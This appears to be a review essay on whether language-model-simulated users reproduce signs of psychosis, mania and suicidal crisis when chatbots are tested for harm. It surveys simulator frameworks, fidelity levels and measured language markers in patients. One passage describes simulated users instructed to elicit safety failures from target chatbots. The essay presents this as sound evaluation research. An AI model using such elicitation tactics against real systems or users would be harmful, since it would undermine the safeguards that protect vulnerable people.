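# Do Language-Model-Simulated Users Faithfully Reproduce Signs of Psychosis, Mania or Crisis?

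## Simulated users, psychiatric states and what counts as a faithful copy

A simulated user is a language model instructed to write the human side of a conversation. Developers use simulated users to test chatbots for shopping, coding and customer service, because a model can hold a thousand conversations overnight and repeat them after each software update. People also bring delusions, grandiose plans made on little sleep, and thoughts of suicide to general-purpose chatbots, so researchers now simulate those users to find out whether a chatbot makes things worse. The findings apply to real people only if the model writes enough like a patient, which can mean several different things.

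### How a simulator-based harm test runs

A researcher writes a profile, a short text describing who the user is and what they want. A language model is given the profile and plays the user in a conversation with the target chatbot, the system under test. A judge, usually a third language model, then scores the chatbot's replies against a written rubric.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, built one of the fuller versions, SIM-VAIL. Three psychiatrists created thirty profiles by crossing five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as confirmation of a belief or approval for a risky act. One psychosis profile has the model play someone who suspects that others are watching or signalling to them, and describe coincidences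 in a way that encourages the chatbot to find meaning in them. All profiles share an instruction to "speak naturally as that user", stay in character, and never ask for explicit methods of self-harm or violence. The simulated user and the chatbot then alternate messages for at most ten rounds. The judge scores each exchange and the whole conversation from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as reinforcing distorted beliefs and enabling risky action.

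In SIM-VAIL, the model that simulates the user is also instructed to plan messages likely to draw a safety failure out of the target chatbot. People in a psychotic episode do not ordinarily write with that aim. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their simulated users as approximations built to stress-test chatbots, "not empirically calibrated digital twins of real patients". A stress test does not need to be as realistic as an estimate of how often real users come to harm.

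For suicide risk, *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 personas that differ in risk level, isolation, recent triggers and willingness to disclose. Clinicians set the mix at 30 high-risk, 30 medium-risk, 30 low-risk and 10 no-risk users. The judge answers up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no, starting with those about the most severe failings. Some designs have no live user. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026), a model rewrote published case vignettes of psychosis as single first-person messages. The target chatbot therefore receives a model's paraphrase of a clinician's summary of a patient.

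Researchers simulate users because they cannot ethically have a person in a manic episode talk to a chatbot to see whether it encourages her to empty her savings. Hired actors avoid that problem, but as Belli and colleagues point out, they are expensive, do not scale and raise ethical questions of their own, while a fixed script cannot respond to what the chatbot has just written. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) also cites privacy, ethics and potential harm as limits on direct experiments with vulnerable people.

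Recorded conversations would be the natural alternative to simulation, but they are scarce and private. The shortage also affects attempts to check the simulators. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated depressed patients with crowd-sourced and acted human conversations because it lacked clinical recordings.

### Psychosis, mania and suicidal crisis

*Understanding Psychosis*, a guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), defines psychosis as a collection of symptoms involving some loss of contact with reality, typically delusions and hallucinations. A delusion is a fixed false belief held despite strong evidence against it, such as the belief that people on television are sending the viewer special messages. A hallucination is the perception of something others do not see, hear or otherwise sense, such as a voice giving orders. Speech can also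 become incoherent. Psychosis is a state, not a diagnosis. It can occur in schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or severe depression, and sleep loss or drugs can also cause it.

Mania is a period, typically a week or longer, of abnormally elevated or irritable mood and unusually high energy. The person sleeps little without feeling tired, talks fast, feels exceptionally able or important, and takes risks with money, work or sex. Mania is the defining feature of bipolar I disorder. It can include delusions, so a person can be both manic and psychotic, although test designers usually write separate profiles for the two.

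Suicidal crisis has no agreed definition. No edition of the DSM, the American diagnostic manual, includes a diagnosis for the acute suicidal state, as Galynker, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Suicide Crisis Syndrome*, note in arguing for one. Their proposal centres on an overwhelming urgency to escape a situation that feels both unbearable and inescapable. The person must also show at least one symptom from each of four groups:

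- emotional disturbance, such as emotional pain or extreme anxiety
- loss of control over thoughts, such as rumination
- hyperarousal, such as agitation or insomnia
- social withdrawal, which includes evasive communication with people close to them

Galynker and colleagues deliberately left stated suicidal thoughts off the list, because up to three quarters of people who die by suicide had denied any intent when they last saw a health professional. *Symptoms of the suicide crisis syndrome and associated risk factors* explains that a rival proposal, Acute Suicidal Affective Disturbance, makes intent a key feature. Anyone who writes a crisis profile for a simulated user takes a side in this dispute, knowingly or not, by deciding whether the user discloses suicidal intent. The choice matters because a user who announces a wish to die in the first message poses quite a different problem for a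 chatbot from one who insists that everything is fine.

### What a person says and how they say it

Psychiatrists distinguish the content of thought from its form. Delusions, grand plans and suicidal intent are content. Formal thought disorder is a disturbance of form. Clinicians cannot observe disorganised thinking directly, so they infer it from how a person's speech is put together, whatever the speech is about. *What is schizophrenia* lists the common signs as speech that slips off track, misses the question or takes long detours.

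This invented message has psychotic content but is orderly in form: "My neighbour's porch light blinks twice whenever I open this app. He is keeping a record of what I tell you." Another invented message is disordered in form but contains no delusion: "I wanted to ask about the bus, they're mostly red, my sister read everything, then the library shut, so do I pay at the window?" A chatbot could make a serious mistake by agreeing with the first message. It might answer the second by explaining how bus fares work, without detecting that the writer is unwell.

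The distinction between content and form also applies to mania and suicidal crisis. A manic user's plan to resign tomorrow and found three companies is content, while the pace and the jumps between topics are form. In a suicidal crisis, the intent to die is content, and a flat three-word reply is form.

Formal thought disorder is difficult to simulate because of how it is detected. Palaniyappan, Delgaram-Nejad and Chen (2026), in *How to Elicit Thought Disorder During Clinical Interviews*, stress that it consists of signs a clinician observes, unlike hallucinations, which patients report. An interviewer often has to draw out these signs with open-ended talk, abstract questions or a story to retell, because ordinary dialogue helps patients organise what they say. The disorder can appear in letters, texts and emails, but patients who show it in speech do not always show it in writing, and readers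 can mistake the conventions of texting for illness. Findings from recorded interviews can therefore be applied to typed chat only by inference.

Disorganisation affects roughly half of patients with schizophrenia, according to *What is schizophrenia*. A simulated psychotic user can therefore realistically write a well-organised message, but a simulator that produces only such messages would be a poor copy of the group.

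Profiles mostly specify content rather than form. All six psychosis profiles that Weilnhammer and colleagues used describe themes and aims, such as being watched, being chosen or trusting only the chatbot, and none specifies disorganised writing. One of their mania profiles, however, specifies an energised, enthusiastic tone. Form is also limited because messages strictly alternate, so a simulated user cannot send nine in a row at four in the morning.

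### Five levels of fidelity

Researchers who build simulators for other purposes have already found that one score is not enough. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied simulated users who work with AI agents on web apps and documents. They measure separately whether the simulated users rank the agents correctly by quality, whether as a group they behave like real users, and whether each one keeps the goals, constraints and persona of the individual it represents. For psychiatric harm tests, it helps to distinguish five levels.

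Plausibility is the easiest standard to meet. A reader judges whether a person could have written a single message. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked clinicians whether a simulated message was "the kind of thing you could imagine a real person saying", on a scale from 1 (clearly artificial) to 5 (reads as genuine). This test catches obvious faults. Belli and colleagues found that their early simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time, thanked the chatbot profusely and put their states of mind between asterisks.

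At a second level, researchers compare averages. They compute the mean of a linguistic marker, a measurable feature of language that differs on average between people in a psychiatric state and others, in both simulated and human text. Hoang and colleagues, working on depression, score message length as 100 × exp(−|log(simulated length ÷ human length)|). Equal lengths score 100, and a simulator that writes twice or half as much as people do scores 50. A reader judging messages one at a time could not produce this score, because a long message can be plausible on its own and becomes a fault only when nearly all the messages are long.

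The third level is spread, or how much users differ from one another. Simulated and real users can behave the same on average even when the individuals in each group behave differently. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) notes that researchers typically measure fidelity on single responses or features, and it compares whole distributions of behaviour instead.

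A simulator can produce patients who are each plausible but who vary too little as a group. The PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, for example, lists nine symptoms, which the patient rates from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Suppose three patients each rate six symptoms at 3 and three at 0, with the zeros on items 1 to 3 for the first patient, 4 to 6 for the second and 7 to 9 for the third. Each patient scores 18. Three simulated patients who answer 2 to every item also score 18, and any one of their forms could belong to a real person. The average for each item is also the same in both groups, since (3 + 3 + 0) ÷ 3 = 2. However, the absolute differences between items add up to 18 points for any two patients in the first group and 0 for any two simulated patients.

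Item 9 asks about thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead. One of the three invented patients has no such thoughts and two have them nearly every day, but all three simulated patients have them at the same intermediate frequency. A chatbot test that used the simulated group would therefore include no one at either extreme.

*The Average Patient* (2026) explains why a simulator might behave this way. Simulated patients can differ only through profile information that affects their answers or through randomness in the answers themselves. A profile that names one of four severities carries at most two bits. Similarly, the six psychosis profiles in SIM-VAIL can contribute at most log₂ 6, about 2.6 bits, to the differences between opening messages, and the model's random sampling has to supply the rest. Extending the argument to psychosis is an inference, and it doesn't prove how alike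 the messages are, because free text leaves much more room for randomness than a questionnaire does. Adding random traits to the profiles would not fully solve the problem. Belli and colleagues assigned most persona traits independently, but in real people isolation, past suicidal thoughts and present risk tend to occur together.

The fourth level is change over a conversation, including the user's reaction to what the chatbot writes. Li and colleagues give the example of an anxious patient who avoids personal topics at first and opens up as trust grows. This is hard to measure because a new chatbot replies differently from the one in the recording, so the recording no longer shows how the user would respond. Zhou and colleagues describe this problem in their own sessions. One way around it is to vary the chatbot deliberately. In *ConvApparel*, a Google dataset described in *Simulated Customers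 Never Walk Away* (2026), human shoppers talk to both good and bad recommenders, giving researchers human reactions to each for comparison. The psychiatric counterpart would pair a chatbot that endorses a delusion with one that gently questions it, which raises the same ethical problem that led researchers to simulate users.

The last level is whether simulated users elicit the same behaviour from the target chatbot as real users would. This is the level that matters for a harm test. The strict version requires the rate of harmful replies to match, while the looser version requires only that the chatbots rank in the same order.

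The probability of a whole conversation, with user messages u and chatbot replies r, shows how this level depends on the others:

P(u₁) × P(r₁ | u₁) × P(u₂ | u₁, r₁) × P(r₂ | u₁, r₁, u₂) × …

The target chatbot supplies every r factor, so those factors are the same whether the user is real or simulated. If a simulator matched real users on every u factor, it would produce the same conversations with the same frequencies, and the chatbot's behaviour would match too. But a simulator can also give the right test result without matching real users. If a chatbot responded only to the topic of a message, it would respond the same way to a delusion expressed in an organised way and one expressed in a disorganised way, so a simulator that got the form wrong would still give the right result. Whether real chatbots are this insensitive to form has to be tested, and a difference between simulated and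 real users on some linguistic marker does not answer that question.

### Which evidence bears on which level

| Kind of evidence | What it can inform | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of patients' language | The human side of averages and spread | Whether any simulator matches |
| Comparisons of simulated and human text | Averages, spread and, with full dialogues, change over time | Whether the target chatbot reacts to the differences |
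| Symptom questionnaires | Spread in which symptoms users have | Form, since a ticked box contains no sentences |
| Clinicians' ratings of realism | Plausibility | Spread, if raters see messages one at a time |
| Logs of real chats | The human side of change over time, and effect on the chatbot through replay | How the person would have answered a different reply |
| Experiments on simulators | Whichever levels the experimenters measure before and after a change | The levels they do not measure |
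| The same test run with people and with simulators | Effect on the chatbot | People in crisis, whom ethics excludes |

The last kind of evidence exists for ordinary tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) directly compared 31 simulators with 451 people on a 165-task test of AI agents that researchers normally run with simulated users. For psychosis, mania and suicidal crisis, the nearest substitute is replay, in which researchers give a target chatbot the recorded history of a real conversation and score its next reply. The content and form of the user's messages then come from a real person. But replay stops after that one reply, because that person is not there to respond to it.

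## Measured language changes in psychosis

Testing whether a simulator matches patients in average and spread requires measurements from patients. Researchers have measured language in psychosis for about two decades, mostly from recorded speech. The typical participant has schizophrenia or a closely related disorder and describes a picture for a minute or answers a short list of questions. Software then computes numerical measures from the transcript. Because the data come mostly from people with schizophrenia and related disorders, applying the findings to psychosis that comes from mania, drugs or sleep loss is an inference.

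### Computing semantic similarity

The marker with the most research behind it, and the most trouble, is semantic similarity. An embedding model represents each word or sentence as a vector, a list of numbers, and gives similar vectors to words that turn up in similar company. The similarity of two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough for an invented example. Let the first number stand for weather and the second for family:

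- A: "It rained all through my sister's visit" = (4, 3)
- B: "My sister can't stand the rain" = (3, 4)
- C: "My sister has two boys" = (0, 5)

Each vector has length 5, so the cosine is the dot product divided by 25. The cosine is (12 + 12) ÷ 25 = 0.96 for A and B, 20 ÷ 25 = 0.80 for B and C, and 15 ÷ 25 = 0.60 for A and C. Speaking the sentences in the order A, B, C gives an average of 0.88 between neighbouring sentences, while the order A, C, B gives 0.70. Repeating A three times gives an average of 1.

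A high score can therefore come from a speaker who stays on topic or from one who repeats themselves. Some researchers compare each word with the next, some compare each sentence with the next, and others compare all the words within a sliding window of the transcript.

### Closer together or further apart?

The psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler characterised schizophrenia by a "loosening of associations". If he was right, neighbouring words and sentences should be less similar in meaning in patients' speech than in healthy people's. Many researchers have worked from that expectation since 2007, and some recent results still fit it. Premananth and Espy-Wilson (2025), in *A Computational Approach to Analyzing Disrupted Language in Schizophrenia*, analysed unscripted interviews with 39 people and found an average similarity between neighbouring sentences of 0.27 in schizophrenia and 0.28 in healthy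 speakers. The gap is very small, and the patients had mostly mild to moderate symptoms.

Other teams found the opposite, that patients' words are more alike than those of healthy speakers. Alonso-Sánchez, Ford and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive changes in descriptive discourse in First Episode Schizophrenia*, recorded 46 acutely unwell patients. Half had never taken an antipsychotic, and the rest had taken one for about three days. Average word similarity within a sliding ten-word window was 0.421 for patients and 0.400 for 36 healthy speakers. The groups overlap heavily, since the standard deviation among patients (0.031) is larger than the difference between the averages. *Neurophysiological dynamics related to perception, action, and language in schizophrenia* (2026), a small study, reports a far larger difference in the same direction, with patients scoring 1.85 standard deviations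 above controls on a combined measure of how alike a speaker's words and sentences are.

The broadest test so far also mostly found higher similarity in patients' speech, across embedding models and methods of comparison. *Systematic evaluation of semantic similarity across language models for schizophrenia spectrum disorders* (Nikzad, Cong and colleagues, 2026) compared 152 patients with 76 healthy volunteers. It ran the same speech through six embedding models and three levels of cleaning, and compared words, windows and sentences.

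Nikzad and colleagues' results also depended on the language model and on how they cleaned the transcripts. Three of the models (GloVe, LSA and Word2Vec) give a word the same vector wherever it occurs, while RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Llama compute the vector from the surrounding text. Cleaning matters because repeated words that are close together, as in "I, I went, um, I went home", raise similarity unless a researcher deletes them as disfluencies. RoBERTa gave the most features that separated patients from controls when the transcripts were cleaned least. GPT-2 gave the largest single difference between the groups after both disfluencies and common function words were removed. The direction of the differences was mostly the same across these choices, so software alone is unlikely to explain the older findings.

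Symptoms may explain more of these language changes. Psychiatrists call delusions, hallucinations and disorganised speech positive symptoms because they add something to ordinary experience. Negative symptoms are losses, such as flat emotion, withdrawal and having little to say. *Automated, Objective Speech and Language Markers of Longitudinal Changes in Psychosis Symptoms* (Tang, Spilka and colleagues, 2024) followed 66 patients from hospital admission for up to six months. Worse thought disorder was associated with a smaller minimum distance between neighbouring sentences. Worse negative symptoms were associated with a larger average distance, particularly at follow-up, perhaps because those patients named one element of a picture and moved on without elaborating.

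The published version, *Automated speech and language markers of longitudinal changes in psychosis symptoms* (2025), gives an example of the first pattern. A participant describing a picture says twice that it is dusk, then that morning is unlikely, and then that it could be morning "because you know mice and stuff". Each sentence is close in meaning to the one before, and the listener learns almost nothing.

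On this account, disorganised patients as a group would show higher sentence similarity than healthy speakers, and withdrawn patients would show lower similarity. *Changes in speech reflect changes in psychotic symptom severity* (Just, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) supports the prediction about withdrawn patients. In its sample of 95 German-speaking patients, lower similarity was associated with more severe negative symptoms. But the account does not fit what Alonso-Sánchez and colleagues found when they saw 20 of their patients again after six months. Similarity had risen most in those whose negative symptoms had worsened.

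That follow-up also makes it harder to interpret similarity as a sign of acute psychosis. Over the six months, the patients' average score for positive symptoms fell from 12.5 to 5.2, so their delusions and hallucinations had largely receded. Yet their similarity across the whole picture description rose from 0.337 to 0.353, while in healthy speakers it stayed roughly the same.

The closest human counterpart to a simulated user in an acute episode is the group that Alonso-Sánchez and colleagues recorded at first presentation. Similarity was modestly higher in that group. A model that portrays psychosis by jumping between unrelated subjects would therefore fit Bleuler's description but not that group's measurements.

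### Similarity is a poor guide to coherence

Both camps had often assumed that similarity reflects coherence, meaning how easily a listener can follow. *Reduced linguistic coherence in psychosis defies semantic similarity accounts* (He, Grodzki and colleagues, 2026) tests that assumption, starting with a sentence about a fox jumping over a tree. Its neighbouring words have an average similarity of 0.160 in one common embedding model. Scrambling them into the nonsensical "fox tree jumped over the a" raises the average to 0.194, because "fox" and "tree" are now next to each other.

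He and colleagues then computed 131 measures on 4,800 English, 1,002 Danish and 500 Chinese texts from the general population, all with expert ratings of coherence. Only six measures tracked the ratings consistently in all three languages, and average similarity between neighbouring words was not among them. With one model, this similarity rose with coherence in English but fell as coherence rose in Chinese.

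Perplexity was among the six. It measures how badly a language model predicts each next word:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

Suppose a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. The perplexity would be the same if the model had chosen among four equally likely words each time. If the last word had a probability of 1/2,048 instead, the perplexity would be 16, so a single strange word can raise the perplexity of a short text a lot.

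Higher perplexity was only weakly correlated with lower coherence ratings. The strongest correlation, −0.36, was in English. He et al. then studied picture descriptions by 94 people. Raters who did not know the diagnoses found first-episode patients clearly less coherent than healthy speakers, and people with long-standing schizophrenia somewhat less coherent. Perplexity was again associated with the ratings, but the association was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047).

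In this clinical sample, one version of word similarity also tracked the coherence ratings, with about the same strength and in the traditional direction, with less similar words going with less coherent speech. So the case against similarity is stronger for ordinary texts than for patients' speech. The human ratings are also an unreliable standard, because agreement between raters averaged 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. No automatic measure can match ratings closely when the raters differ that much.

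Premananth and Espy-Wilson measured surprisal, which is closely related to perplexity. A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it, and they added up these values over each sentence. The totals averaged 50.98 for speakers with schizophrenia and 50.45 for healthy speakers, a difference of about one per cent. Longer sentences have higher totals even when their words are ordinary, so a difference this small could come from length alone.

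A simulated user could therefore match patients on similarity whether its language is easy to follow or gibberish. Perplexity narrows this down a little, but someone still has to read the transcripts to find out whether a simulator reproduces incoherence.

### Drift from the question

Clinicians call an answer tangential when it misses the question or wanders off from it. *Reverse Prompting* (Nenchev, Montag and Just, 2025) measures tangentiality by giving a language model only the answer, asking it to guess the question, and computing the cosine similarity between the guess and the real question. In a published transcript used to illustrate the method, a patient who is asked which city he or she is from talks about ancestors who might be Irish, French or Scandinavian. The model guesses that the interviewer asked about family background or ethnic origin.

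Nenchev and colleagues applied this to interviews in German with 107 people with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder and 66 controls. The interviewer asked participants what each of four emotions meant to them, when they had felt it, and why they thought they had felt it then. Three small open models guessed the questions from the answers, producing 36,162 guesses in all. Guesses from patients' answers were further from the actual questions than guesses from controls' answers (β = −0.165, p < .001).

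That headline figure describes only the first question about fear, the reference case in their statistical model. For the other two questions the model contains corrections, which can be added up:

| Question about fear | Controls | Patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it mean to you? | 0.86 | 0.69 | −0.17 |
| Describe a situation where you felt it | 0.53 | 0.45 | −0.07 |
| Why did you feel it then? | 0.45 | 0.44 | −0.01 |

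The gap has nearly disappeared by the third question. Nenchev and colleagues suggest that healthy speakers elaborate and digress more as the interview goes on, while the difficulty with patients' answers stays fairly constant. The difference may also shrink because the reason for a feeling gives few clues to the exact wording of the question, whoever is speaking. Under either explanation, the effect depends on what the interviewer asks, and Nenchev and colleagues consider it too weak to classify individuals.

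This marker looks the easiest of all to use in a chatbot test. The chatbot's questions serve as the true questions, and a researcher can run the same guessing procedure on real and simulated replies.

### How much patients say and how they build it

The patients with schizophrenia in Nenchev and colleagues' study spoke more on average than the controls, contrary to the common picture of someone who barely speaks. They averaged 1,094 words and word-like units over the interview, and the controls 922. The researchers report no significance test for this difference, and individuals varied widely, with standard deviations of 894 and 550. The patients also used more sentences, 90 on average against 63. That works out at shorter sentences, about 12 units each against 15 for controls.

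In other samples, people with more severe symptoms say less. *Cross-linguistic benchmarking of NLP metrics for psychosis research* (Stein, Bobrovskiy and colleagues, 2026) compared 51 automatic measures on German and Russian speech, with word count, sentence count and sentence length as simple baselines. Few of the more complex measures beat these baselines. In the Russian sample, no measure correlated more strongly with overall symptom severity than word count (r = −0.35). In the German sample, the correlation for sentence length was −0.28, and a handful of measures correlated slightly more strongly.

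Positive and negative symptoms are again associated with opposite changes in how much patients speak. *Measurement of schizophrenia symptoms through speech analysis from PANSS interview recordings* (2025) reports that patients with more severe positive symptoms spoke more and paused for less time, while those with more severe negative symptoms spoke less. According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Study finds associations between particular speech patterns and particular schizophrenia symptoms* (2026), Silvia Ciampelli and colleagues found a similar pattern in 356 Dutch and 72 American participants, with positive symptoms linked to longer utterances and negative symptoms to reduced output.

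An average word count can hide the fact that some patients talk a lot and others say almost nothing. In the one-minute picture descriptions that Alonso-Sánchez and colleagues collected, patients and controls averaged almost the same number of words (68 and 71), but the standard deviation was 30 among patients and 15 among controls.

Word count may also fail to distinguish psychosis from depression. Stein and colleagues also studied Russian speakers with depression, and the measures that best separated people with psychosis from healthy controls were largely the same ones that separated people with depression from controls. Across all measures, the two sets of differences correlated at 0.85. A simulated user could therefore match patients with psychosis on the strongest markers and resemble someone with depression just as closely. One exception was the use of particles, small words such as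 "not", which was higher than in controls among people with psychosis and somewhat lower among people with depression.

A speech graph shows how a speaker returns to earlier words. Each distinct word is a node, and an arrow runs from every word to the one that follows it. "The dog saw the cat and the cat ran" has nine words, six nodes and eight arrows. All six nodes are linked, so they form one connected component. Five of them form a strongly connected component, in which a path along the arrows leads from any word to any other. "Ran" is excluded because no arrow leaves it. Just and colleagues computed the largest connected component in a sliding window of 100 words and found smaller ones in patients with more severe negative symptoms (r = −0.37). The total number of words correlated with negative symptoms almost as strongly in the same patients (r = −0.36), so the graph may add little to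 a simple word count.

To measure syntax, Just and colleagues counted the layers of dependency between a sentence's main word and its most deeply embedded word. Patients with more negative and more disorganised symptoms used sentences with fewer layers. *Neurophysiological dynamics* also reports simpler syntax in patients, by 1.23 standard deviations. Yet Tang and colleagues found more subordinate clauses in patients with worse thought disorder. These findings could both be true if the added constructions are phrases like "or something like that", as they are in the description of dusk. Such phrases raise the count of subordinate structures without making a sentence more intricate.

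The evidence on pronouns is also inconsistent. Nenchev and colleagues, summarising earlier work, call increased use of the first-person singular a consistent marker, but the introduction to *Quantifying improvement of psychotic symptoms in clozapine-treated schizophrenia* lists decreased use of first-person pronouns among the reported findings. These findings don't justify failing a simulated user for saying "I" too often or too seldom.

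### Delusions in orderly sentences

None of these markers detects a delusion itself, and many patients speak in an orderly way. *Linguistic findings in persons with schizophrenia* (Ehlen, Montag and colleagues, 2023), a review of 143 articles, cites rates of formal thought disorder of 55% in one sample in the early stages of psychotic disorders, 19% in another at a first episode of schizophrenia, and 27% for clinically impairing thought disorder in schizophrenia overall. *Speech analytics across the schizophrenia spectrum disorders* gives a range of 25% to 75%. Part of the variation presumably comes from where clinicians set the threshold.

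Clinicians rated each symptom in He and colleagues' sample from 1 (absent) to 7 (extreme). First-episode patients had a median score of 5 for delusions and 3 for disorganisation. People with long-standing, stable schizophrenia had medians of 2.5 and 1, so clinicians detected no disorganisation in at least half of them.

The content and form of speech are partly related, though. Among the same patients, those with worse delusions tended to receive lower coherence ratings (r = −0.42). That correlation explains only about 18% of the variation, so many people with severe delusions could still speak coherently. Tang and colleagues tested 50 language features against unusual thought content, the rating closest to delusions, and found no significant relationship. Suspicious patients did use fewer nouns and more conjunctions such as "because", which may reflect attempts to explain how things connect.

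Ehlen and colleagues report that disorganised speech tends to get worse when patients talk about distressing things. The same person might ask a chatbot an orderly question about a recipe, then become hard to follow two messages later when the subject turns to the people he believes are following him. This example extrapolates from clinical interviews. If the pattern holds in chat, a faithful simulator would have to vary how disorganised the writing is within a conversation as well as between users, which a fixed style instruction in a profile would not capture.

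### From recorded speech to typed chat

Typing removes some of the clearest markers of psychosis. Ciampelli and colleagues linked hallucinations to quieter speech with less variation in pitch, and flattened emotion to quieter speech and shorter sentences. Of those, only sentence length can appear in a chat message. Pauses and speaking rate are also lost unless the chat software logs keystroke timing. Repetitions and false starts can remain, but a writer can delete them before sending the message.

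Measures of similarity, perplexity, graphs and syntax can in principle still be computed, but they need more text than a chat message usually holds. He and colleagues left out any text with too few units to compare, Premananth and Espy-Wilson measured similarity only in answers of at least three sentences, and the graph measure that Just and colleagues used needs a window of 100 words. Most of these methods yield nothing from a message like "they know i'm home". Researchers can join a user's messages together, but this removes the chatbot replies that prompted them, so two neighbouring sentences may look unrelated only because a question stood between them.

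There is little direct evidence on how patients type, partly because researchers have avoided collecting it. Ehlen and colleagues excluded studies of texts that patients had published on the internet. Stein and colleagues used only speech from people who had consented, because social media users have not agreed to have their posts searched for signs of mental illness. Earlier reports cited by He and colleagues found increased similarity between consecutive words in both speech and writing, and the team argues that loosened associations should not depend on the medium. They also warn that planning, disfluency and turn-taking differ between speech and writing and may weaken the correlations.

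Typing also adds noise to these measures. Misspellings and abbreviations are improbable to a language model, so they raise perplexity even when the writer is well. Missing full stops can merge sentences and make the syntax look deeper than it is. Nenchev and colleagues note that interviews with set questions give more consistent results than free conversation. Several of the spoken figures come from such interviews, whereas chatbot users choose their own subjects.

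Simulated typed messages should therefore not be expected to match numerical values from speech, such as the similarity of 0.421 for a spoken picture description. The direction of a difference between people with and without psychosis might carry over, but testing even that requires typed text from both groups, scored with the same embedding model and cleaned in the same way as the simulated messages.

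## Measured language changes in mania and suicidal crisis

Unusual speech is part of how psychiatrists diagnose mania. The DSM describes it as "rapid, pressured, loud and difficult to interrupt", often with jokes, puns and irrelevant remarks. A finding that manic patients are talkative therefore partly reflects how clinicians selected them. Judging a simulator requires knowing how large the differences are and how many remain when a person types. Suicidal crisis has no agreed criteria of this kind, so researchers usually compare people who report suicidal thoughts with people who don't.

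### Mania in interviews and word tasks

*Speech and Language Markers of Bipolar Disorder* (Zaher, Ahrens and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 studies of recorded speech. Of these, 24 measured features of the voice, such as pitch and pauses, and 19 measured words and sentences. Each study had between 4 and 141 participants with bipolar disorder, and the methods differed too much for the reviewers to combine the results statistically. In the studies of words, manic speech had more derailment (sliding from one subject to another), more grammatical errors and more repetition. Few researchers have tried to replicate these findings. Most of the studies of words recorded people between mood episodes, so a difference between bipolar and healthy speakers is not necessarily a feature of mania.

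Zaher and colleagues place bipolar speech between healthy speech and speech in schizophrenia on many measures. That ordering may not hold during an acute episode. Kircher, Stein and Nagels (2021), in *Differences in single positive formal thought disorder symptoms*, cite a meta-analysis of 14 studies in which formal thought disorder was about as severe in acutely ill manic patients as in acutely ill patients with schizophrenia. It was more severe in schizophrenia only among stable patients. A simulated user in a manic episode should therefore not simply be a milder version of one with schizophrenia.

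Kircher and colleagues then compared 16 acutely ill manic patients with 16 patients who had schizophrenia. The groups were similar in age, verbal IQ, cognitive test results and overall severity of thought disorder that adds something to speech, such as derailment. Clinicians rated each patient after a 50-minute interview. The manic patients scored higher for pressured speech (1.38 against 0.81) and logorrhoea, or excessive talking (2.19 against 1.44). The differences were roughly 0.6 and 0.7 standard deviations, but neither was statistically significant. With 16 people per group and a strict threshold of p < 0.003, the study would have missed most differences of that size.

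Two differences did pass the threshold. Patients with schizophrenia more often said a fair amount while conveying little (1.44 against 0.13), and more often stuck to ideas they had already mentioned (1.0 against 0.06). This evidence suggests that a manic user wanders off topic but still conveys information. However, most earlier studies found empty speech to be more typical of mania, and Kircher and colleagues concede that their small sample may explain the disagreement.

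Flight of ideas, the rapid movement from one thought to the next, is easier to count when people produce single words. In *Thought and language disturbance in bipolar disorder quantified via process-oriented verbal fluency measures*, Weiner, Doignon-Camus and colleagues (2019) asked 93 people with bipolar disorder, 25 of them manic, and 31 healthy people to list words. In one task, participants could say any word. The researchers counted a switch whenever a participant moved to a new category, so the invented list "robin, sparrow, hammer, drill, Tuesday" contains two. Manic patients switched more often than healthy, depressed or recovered participants but did not produce more words. Mood state accounted for about 14% of the variation in switching.

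When participants named animals in another task, manic patients produced longer runs of similar-sounding words, such as "cat" and "bat", than healthy participants did (p = 0.02). Clinicians call this clanging. The evidence for clanging is weaker than for switching, because the difference across all six groups in the study was not significant (p = 0.07).

Weiner and colleagues suggest that both results arise because in mania one word activates others more widely than usual. Distractibility fits less well, because distracted people should also name things that break the rules of the task, and the manic patients made no more of these errors than anyone else. Among all the patients, those who reported more racing thoughts produced fewer words in the tasks with rules. These results therefore don't support simulating racing thoughts with very long messages.

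### How speech graphs separated mania from schizophrenia

Speech graphs, which link each word to the next, can show whether a speaker who leaves a topic returns to it. For *Speech Graphs Provide a Quantitative Measure of Thought Disorder in Psychosis* (2012), Mota, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked eight patients with mania, eight with schizophrenia and eight healthy people to describe a recent dream and nothing else. The researchers reduced each report to its subjects, verbs and objects, graphed it, and marked every point where the speaker left the dream to talk about waking life.

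Two invented ten-word reports show what the graph measures pick up. To keep the example simple, every word counts as a node:

- A: "I walked home and nobody was there so we left"
- B: "I flew home then I flew north then I flew"

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes (different words) | 10 | 5 |
| Arrows between successive words | 9 | 9 |
| Nodes per word spoken | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Arrows joining a pair of words that is joined more than once | 0 | 5 |
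| Steps between the two words furthest apart, ignoring direction | 9 | 2 |

In Report B, three arrows run from "I" to "flew" and two from "then" to "I", for a total of five. Report A is a chain, so getting from "I" to "left" takes nine steps. Report B keeps returning to the same words, so no word is more than two steps from any other.

Manic reports were more like B. Relative to their length, they had fewer nodes and more repeated links than the schizophrenia reports, and their graphs were more compact. They also departed more often into waking life. On this description, manic speech branches off and then returns to the same topics. A simulated user who keeps changing the subject without returning would reproduce the branching but miss the return to earlier topics.

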